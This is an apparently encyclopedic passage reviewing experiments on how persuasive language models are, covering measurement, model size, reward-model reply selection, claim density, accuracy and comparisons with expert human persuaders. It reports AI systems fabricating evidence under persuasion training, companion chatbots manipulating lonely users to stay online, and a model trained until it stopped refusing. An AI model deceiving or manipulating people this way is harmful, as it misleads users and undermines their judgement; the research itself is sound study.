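# How persuasive language models are, and what that does to the influence between users and platforms

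## What persuasion is and how experiments measure it

AI persuasion occurs when an artificial intelligence system changes people's opinions, wishes or actions through what it writes or says to them. Researchers have studied it closely since chatbots came into everyday use, and since 2025 some of their experiments have had tens of thousands of participants. Researchers measure how far a conversation with a chatbot moves an opinion about a tax or a candidate, and whether it changes what people sign, buy or donate. The results also matter for the balance of power, because a chatbot that can persuade people gives influence to a campaign that hires it, the company that runs it or the person who uses it.

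A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, so it can write replies to what people write. A chatbot is a service that lets people talk with such a model, and the platform is the company that runs the service and decides how the model behaves there. After the model has learned from raw text, its developer uses post-training to shape how it behaves in conversation, including how polite it is, which requests it refuses, and how readily it argues a case. Whoever deploys the model can add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see.

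Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used both tools in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with a small open model that refused to make texts more persuasive. They trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories until it stopped refusing, and then on a collection of arguments. In that last stage, its system prompt began "Increase persuasivity."

### Persuasion, manipulation and influence

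Influence is the widest of the three terms. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into coercion, which works by threats or irresistible incentives; exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances; and persuasion, which people can at least in theory resist. It then divides persuasion into appeals to facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. By contrast, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate.

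In the wide sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, including by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. Neither has to be intentional. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion because a system can change beliefs that its designers never meant to affect. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's model LaMDA was sentient.

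Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives familiar cases that each kind of account misses. The trickery account, for example, misses nagging, which hides nothing, and peer pressure, which need not involve a trick. Definitions that combine several of these accounts with an "or" cover more cases but don't explain what the different forms of manipulation have in common.

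Suppose a chatbot argues for a new bypass as a barrister would, giving five true reasons in favour and none against. The user can check each reason and look for the other side. This is persuasion as long as the user knows that the chatbot is an advocate. It comes closer to manipulation when the user thinks the chatbot is a neutral adviser, because the one-sided selection then influences them through a false belief about the source. Researchers often instruct the model to hide its aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) instructed a chatbot to persuade 1,500 British adults with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

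An invented statistic looks easier to classify as deception. If the chatbot says that the bypass will cut accidents by 43% and no such estimate exists, a voter persuaded by that number has been misled. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word deception for causing false beliefs deliberately, and language models produce plausible falsehoods that nobody asked for. It therefore seems more useful to look at the intent of the people who built and instructed the model. A campaign that knows its chatbot invents figures and keeps it running is deceiving voters, while a single unnoticed error is closer to an honest mistake, even though the voter ends up with the same false belief.

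A companion chatbot might tell a lonely user who is about to log off that he is the kindest person it talks to and that nobody else will be there for him tonight. This counts as manipulation because the flattery exploits a weakness and gives him no relevant reason to stay up. A definition that requires hidden influence would exclude this case, since he can see that the message is meant to keep him online. Appealing to emotion is not enough to make a message manipulative, however. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body also work on feelings, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not treat them as obviously manipulative. One account it describes considers whether the feeling is appropriate to the situation, and fear is an appropriate response to the risk of lung cancer.

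Real conversations mix these elements. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Akbulut and colleagues study manipulation, but they call the change they measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to either kind of influence. A measured shift in opinion shows how far people moved, but finding out what the model did to move them requires examining the transcripts.

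### The standard experiment

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same design as the UK experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, received a random political issue and answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk with a model instructed to argue for one side or to join a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. (In many experiments, the control group chats with an AI about a neutral subject.) Conversations had to last at least two turns and could run to ten; on average they lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

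The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end. Researchers usually adjust for each person's starting opinion, which makes the estimate more precise. Some also survey the same people again weeks or months later to measure persistence, the share of the effect that remains.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference between groups to the conversation. If participants chose for themselves, those who opted to argue with a chatbot might be more open-minded than the rest. With random assignment, large groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Dropouts can upset this balance. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some signs that the losses differed between conditions. They repeated the analysis on the assumption that everyone who left had not changed their views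 at all, and the main results held.

The control group also shows how much people's answers change without persuasion. Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre" before and after a conversation. Half of them talk with a persuasive chatbot, and their average rises from 44 to 56. The other half, the control group, chat about cooking, and their average rises from 44 to 46, perhaps because answering the first time made them think about the issue. The persuasive effect is the 10-point gap between the final averages, even though the first group's average rose by 12.

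Published figures do not all use the same comparison. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points when it carried no label. All of their participants talked to the persuasive chatbot, so the figure is a change from before to after and is not directly comparable to effects measured against a control group. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control participants read information cards that favoured one side. Effects in those experiments measure what the conversation added to one-sided reading, which is a harder test than a comparison with a chat about an unrelated topic such as cooking.

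What researchers ask participants also matters. Asking people whether a text is convincing is easier than measuring their opinions twice, but readers can find a text convincing without changing their views. Dalmiere and colleagues measured opinion change in 835 Americans who read texts on ten political issues. Texts by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, changed their opinions no more than a neutral text did.

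### How to read an effect size

A 10-point average shift does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. The table shows three invented groups of 100 people, and the average rises by 10 points in each. A score of 50 is the line between opposing and supporting a policy.

| Where people start | What happens | People who cross 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people at 20, 50 people at 80 | Everyone rises by 10 | 0 |
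| All 100 people at 45 | Everyone rises by 10 | 100 |
| 50 people at 20, 50 people at 80 | 20 opponents jump from 20 to 70, the rest stay put | 20 |

Readers can confuse movement on an opinion scale with the share of people who changed sides, because Hackenburg and colleagues, among others, write "percentage points" for points on the scale. In the peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the draft of a study on elections in three countries, a referee wrote that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded little, and asked how many participants had crossed 50.

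The supplement to the published version, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), reports stated vote choice separately. In the US experiment, conversations with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris raised the share of participants who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points. Because this is a change in the share of people, it can be compared with the effect of political advertising on vote choice, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts at less than one percentage point.

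To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The result is written *d*. A *d* of 0.25 means the averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The answers of two groups that far apart overlap almost entirely, so knowing which group someone was in helps very little in predicting that person's answer, even though the groups differ on average.

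Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between changes in attitudes and changes in behaviour. Telling the model to argue from information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes and the least effective for changing behaviour, such as signing a petition. The 0 to 100 scale measures opinions, so claims about turnout, donations or purchases need experiments that measure those behaviours.

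Researchers express the uncertainty in each estimate as a confidence interval. The 95% interval around the 2.1 points for Harris runs from 1.2 to 3.1. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that excludes zero is reasonable evidence of an effect. If the interval includes zero, there may be no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

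Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that telling people they were talking to an AI changed the shift in opinion by 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). They had decided in advance to treat any effect of this label smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. The whole interval falls within that limit, so they could conclude that any effect of the label was small, which is a stronger finding than failing to detect one. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its instructions, the shift was 6.8 points smaller than with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2).

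Preregistration fixes such choices in advance. Before they see the data, researchers file a dated public plan that names their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses. Without one, a team can test many outcomes and publish only those that showed an effect. If a team runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can still run analyses outside the plan, but they must label them. Lin and colleagues mark their American vote-choice figures as exploratory, unlike their analyses of candidate preference and likelihood of voting, and add a statistical correction for the number of tests.

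### Paid participants and the wish to please

People in these experiments have agreed to give their attention and are paid for it, whereas outside an experiment they can leave the conversation whenever they like. Simon considers getting people's attention the difficult part of persuasion, and a simple calculation supports his view. If a conversation moves paid participants by 10 points but only one in twenty of the people a campaign contacts would have that conversation, the average effect across everyone contacted is about half a point. Even that estimate assumes that people who take part without pay respond as the paid participants did. People who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may be easier to persuade than those who do not, as Lin's team conceded to a referee. However, the British participants continued for five turns more than their payment required, so they cannot have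 found the conversations very tedious.

There is little evidence of large demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and oblige. They seem a natural concern here because participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for these effects in studies with more than 12,000 people and argue that online survey experiments are robust to them. Three later preregistered experiments with 2,254 participants found no evidence of them (*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*). de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the field and judged their potential impact to be limited.

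The disclosure experiment also suggests that participants weren't shifting their answers to be helpful. If they had been, a notice stating the chatbot's goal should have increased the shift, but it cut the shift by about half. This evidence is weak because some participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist.

### Who gains influence over whom

The same measured effect can serve quite different people. Most political experiments imitate the case in which a third party, such as a campaign, an advertiser or a foreign government, uses a model to persuade the people who talk to it. Burtell and Woodside expect AI to shift persuasive power towards those with money, personal data and technical expertise. They add that if anyone can buy persuasion as a commercial service, money might be the only thing a persuader needs.

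A platform can also influence its own users without an outside client. It may want them to spend more time or money rather than change their opinions. In an experiment from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants received $3 to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six farewells, including a plain "Goodbye and take care" and others taken from real companion apps. Participants could then stay for up to ten more minutes, and the researchers measured whether they did. The two kinds of influence can also combine. Burtell and Woodside (2023) raised the possibility that a companion app could suggest a restaurant for dinner because the restaurant had paid the platform for the mention.

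Users can also influence others through an AI of their own, which writes, argues or bargains for them against a company, an employer or an official. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shin and Kim of more than 780,000 consumer complaints, along with a small test of complaints written by ChatGPT. AI-generated texts led to a favourable outcome in 42.9% of cases, compared with 36.4% for the original human texts. Most of this evidence is observational, and consumers who use a chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways that help their case.

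## What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most of the evidence on why some chatbots persuade better than others comes from one project. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, published in *Science*) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, how they had trained it, the strategy it was prompted to use, and whether it received information about the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each.

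The strongest models in the study were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were among the leading models of early 2025. Developers have since released more capable ones, so the figures may understate how persuasive current chatbots are.

### Conversation and model size

Talking with a model changed opinions more than reading a text it had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10.5, which is 52% more. With GPT-4o, a conversation moved opinions 41% more than a message did. Part of the difference may be because conversations took longer. They lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read 200 words in about one minute. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

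Larger models were also more persuasive. The researchers measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model on raw text. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), so doubling the compute adds only about half a point. An earlier study of static messages, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had left open whether large models would have more of an advantage in conversation.

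The effect of a model's size is hard to separate from that of its post-training, because each company trains its models in its own undisclosed way. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave a set of open models, whose weights anyone can download, identical training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points among these models. The researchers found no reliable relationship with size among models post-trained by their developers (0.32 points, interval −1.18 to 1.85).

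Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The August 2024 version had a persuasive effect of 8.6 points. The March 2025 version had an effect of 11.8 points, higher than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which the researchers believe are considerably larger models. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, while the fitted line predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers attribute the difference between the two versions to post-training, though they could not see what OpenAI had changed. If they are right, a product update can make a chatbot much more persuasive without anyone having asked for that.

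### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

Their other method used a reward model, a second model that scores what the first one writes. It worked as follows:

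1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade participants, along with the participants' opinions before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. This copy became the reward model.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 alternative replies to the participant's latest message.
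4. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.
5. When the participant answered, the system repeated the last two steps.

Suppose a participant objects that a new bypass would only attract more traffic. In one candidate reply, the model concedes the point and moves on to air quality. In another it cites traffic counts from a similar town, and in a third it asks where the participant lives. If citing local figures went with larger shifts in the earlier conversations, the procedure will probably choose the reply with the traffic counts. It selects the most promising of the replies the persuading model generates, without changing the model itself.

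Selection by the reward model added 2.32 points on average to the persuasive effect of open models. The effect of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

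That conclusion needs a qualification, because the small model relied on a reward model that was a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Training the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A campaign with only a laptop and a free model would not have such a reward model unless someone released one.

Using a reward model to select replies increased persuasion much less for models that their developers had already post-trained. It added 0.63 points on average, with no detectable gain in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models produce very similar replies, so the reward model has little to choose from. They also think their procedure underestimates the method, because they compared only replies that followed the same persuasion strategy.

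The 2026 experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues seems to point the other way. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on conspiracy pages, supervised fine-tuning on a collection of arguments increased opinion change by *d* = 0.30. They then added preference optimisation, which uses pairs of texts to make a model more likely to write the more persuasive one in each pair. This had no measurable further effect (*d* = 0.03).

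The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model trained to write like a conspiracy website, so good examples could improve it a lot, whereas the models in the *Science* study had already learned ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues also took their preference pairs from the same collection as their fine-tuning examples, so the pairs added little new information. Their participants read static texts, and they didn't preregister the study. The two studies suggest that training can make a small model more persuasive, but it's still unclear which kind works best.

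### Facts and claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight prompts. In the basic one, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In four others, they told it to tell stories, to show that many people already agreed, to borrow techniques from UK Parliament debates, or to present as many facts and as much evidence as possible. For moral reframing, they told it to tie its position to the participant's values. For deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, they told it to draw out and listen to the participant's views before arguing. In the last prompt, they described all these strategies and let the model choose.

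The information prompt worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% larger than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, even though research on human persuaders supports both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that other models and persuasion styles may give different results, and information prompts do help some models and hurt others.

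To find out why facts worked, the researchers measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether true or false. For example, "The bypass would cost £40 million" counts as a claim, but "the bypass would be wonderful" does not. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

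Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across all the study's conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found the same association in later experiments with human persuaders.

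Claim density does not fully explain persuasiveness. Selection by the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps better-chosen arguments. It is also unclear how much of the persuasion the claims themselves cause. The researchers assigned prompts at random but did not vary the number of claims directly, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change a reply's length, order or tone.

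Newer models can make even more claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the information prompt to GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the original experiments using the same procedure. Some of the difference comes from the prompt, because the older figure covers all eight strategies, not just the information prompt.

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, offer a rival explanation that puts more weight on social signals. They had three older models answer posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion. They then used software to detect signs of trust, support, similarity and other social cues in the replies. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the paper's title. When crowdworkers compared these replies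 with human comments that had changed the poster's mind, in 83% of cases they judged the model's reply more likely to succeed.

Those judgements are predictions about someone else, and nobody measured whether the models' replies changed anyone's opinion. The human comments also give some support to the claim-density account. Those that changed a poster's mind conveyed knowledge more often than other comments did, while trust was among their rarest features. Charity appeals give another reason for caution. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that, in recent experiments, varying a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they reported, but had no consistent effect on donations.

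### Persuasion and accuracy

If a model persuades by making many claims, it matters whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of claims above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. Professional fact-checkers' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84, but the fact-checkers rated only messages written by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

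Accuracy fell when the prompt asked for facts and evidence:

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4.5 scored 12 to 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so the scores themselves are less reliable than the differences between prompts. Other changes that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. Selection by the reward model reduced open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

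However, more persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among the open models with identical training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how developers make a model more persuasive.

The trade-off has two possible explanations. False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because an invented statistic can fit the argument exactly, or they might be a by-product of making many claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the study, suggests that a model may use up the facts it has reliably learned and then turn to weaker material.

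The data favour the by-product explanation. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than the others. They also told one large open model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But this second test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

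To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could be, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive features. The persuasive effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.5 points. The chatbot made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, so a participant saw six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

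Stronger training can reduce honesty more. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and those that earn a reward become more likely. Small open models played the prosecutor in criminal cases from the records of the Old Bailey, a London court. Another language model played the juror, and the reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so fabricated claims were easy to spot. When the juror was sceptical, training raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per case to more than six.

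In a reward-model system like the *Science* study's, the persuader can only send replies it might have written without any training. Reinforcement learning changes the persuader itself, so it can drift much further from the evidence if fabrication helps it persuade. In these simulated trials, fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief. The juror was also a model, so this may not hold for people.

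Wei and colleagues also tested remedies. Instructions about which tactics were acceptable lost their effect during training. Models taught to recognise fabricated evidence did so almost perfectly, but continued to fabricate it themselves. Reducing the reward each time a model used a manipulative tactic worked better, and cut the number of such tactics by more than half. Coercive tactics declined more than falsehoods and distortions did. With this penalty, training also increased the models' persuasiveness by less.

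### Does personal data help?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods they tried added more than one point. They put the participant's starting opinion and written reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, party and ideology. Many people had expected personalisation to be the most dangerous feature of AI persuasion, because a model can easily write a different argument for every voter.

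The best-known evidence on the other side is a debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. It paired 900 participants in the US with either another person or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate. Each participant argued an assigned side in an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

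The researchers compared each condition with debates between two people who had no personal data about each other. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds that a participant would end up closer to the opponent's side by 81.2% (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (1.812 ÷ 2.812), not that it convinced 81% more people. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant.

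These figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so they don't show what the personal data added. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4's results with and without the data. The original article based its claim that personalisation worked on a significant difference between the two (*P* = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this calculation was wrong. The correct estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (*P* = 0.07). According to the correction, this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalisation.

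After the correction, the two studies no longer contradict each other. A standard formula converts the 48.7% into a *d* of roughly 0.22, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.45. If answers in the *Science* study were as spread out as those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which used the same scale, its 0.43 points amount to a *d* of about 0.02, which is inside the interval from the debates. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, too few to distinguish a useful gain from a negligible one.

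The designs might also have produced real differences in effect. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so choosing the right argument for a particular person may have mattered more. The chatbots in the *Science* study could present dozens of facts. Participants in that study could also raise objections during the conversation, so even a chatbot with no personal data could respond to them.

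Dalmiere and colleagues planned their experiment assuming that personalisation works, so they gave every model a profile of the reader. Even with a profile, GPT-4 wrote texts that did no better than neutral ones. The researchers didn't test any model without profiles, so their experiment can't show whether the profiles helped.

Findings on personalisation still conflict, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), partly because the term can mean either showing people that a message was written for them or choosing its content based on their beliefs. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so personalising with poor data could make an appeal less effective.

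The benefit of personalisation also depends on how strong the generic message is. *Sensed but Not Told* notes that the large studies that found little benefit from personalisation compared it with strong generic prompts. Four earlier studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), described by Dalmiere and colleagues, found that messages tailored by ChatGPT had more influence than untailored ones. Tailoring probably adds more to a bland advertisement than to a conversation already full of relevant facts.

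None of these experiments gave a model months of private conversations to draw on, as a chatbot with a memory may have. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer. In it, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model on five consecutive days. For some participants, the model had summaries of their earlier sessions; for others, it had their answers to a long questionnaire; for the rest, it had no personal information. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. However, the model was giving advice and was not trying to persuade anyone of a position.

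## Chatbots against debaters, canvassers and fundraisers

A chatbot that moves opinions by 10 points compared with a control group may still be no more persuasive than a good human advocate. IBM's Project Debater, an early system that argued 80 topics in tests published in 2021, was "still somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters, Noam Slonim of IBM Research said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*.

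Studies of language models then found AI and humans about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, from a search that ended in May 2025. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was *g* = 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). The measure *g* is almost the same as *d*. An earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang (2023) had also found AI no more persuasive than people.

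That average is weak evidence about current chatbots. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single static message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models from 2022 or earlier. The results also varied much more than chance would produce. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, format and topic, and found conversations more persuasive than static messages, but twelve results are too few to separate so many factors reliably.

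One of the seven studies gave the human persuaders a financial reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a ten-question quiz with two answer choices per question. A persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

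Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% against 85.1%). Its lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that. Quiz takers followed Claude less often after confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, which did not happen with human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over human persuaders.

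Those human persuaders had a motive to win but no special skill. *This House Debates AI* pitted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. However, raters decided who had won, and a rater can judge that one side won without being persuaded by it.

### The expert contest

The most demanding comparison comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), later revised and retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to convince 6,923 people. Three experiments measured opinions and one measured donations.

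In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. A web platform then matched them at random with a human persuader, a persuasive AI or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study.

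The researchers sought out strong human opponents for the AI. They held a four-round tournament over three weeks for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and all the other persuaders had to use the same ones. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

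| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | £12 an hour | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | £140 an hour | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
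| 56 elite debaters | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

For each conversation, persuaders earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone 60% as persuasive would earn £9. The four best tournament winners, canvassers and debaters also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The AI's smallest lead in the table, over the debaters, is well above zero (interval 3.1 to 6.1).

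Expertise helped less than one might expect. World-class debaters with three weeks' notice were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random online workers, and the canvassers did about as well as amateurs who had won a three-week tournament. One reason may be that a typed chat with a stranger gives experts little room to use their special skills.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of 275 persuaders, because an average can hide an exceptional individual. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. Most persuaders had held only between 8 and 25 conversations, so the method adjusted individual estimates towards the group's average, which could also hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's (debaters who took part twice have two estimates each). Chance alone would have produced about 16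 if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who started out opposed, at 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of starting opinion and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. In the experiments with debaters, fewer people dropped out of conversations with AI than with humans. AI still led when the researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out.

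### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and debaters might do the same. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. Then they argued the same issues again.

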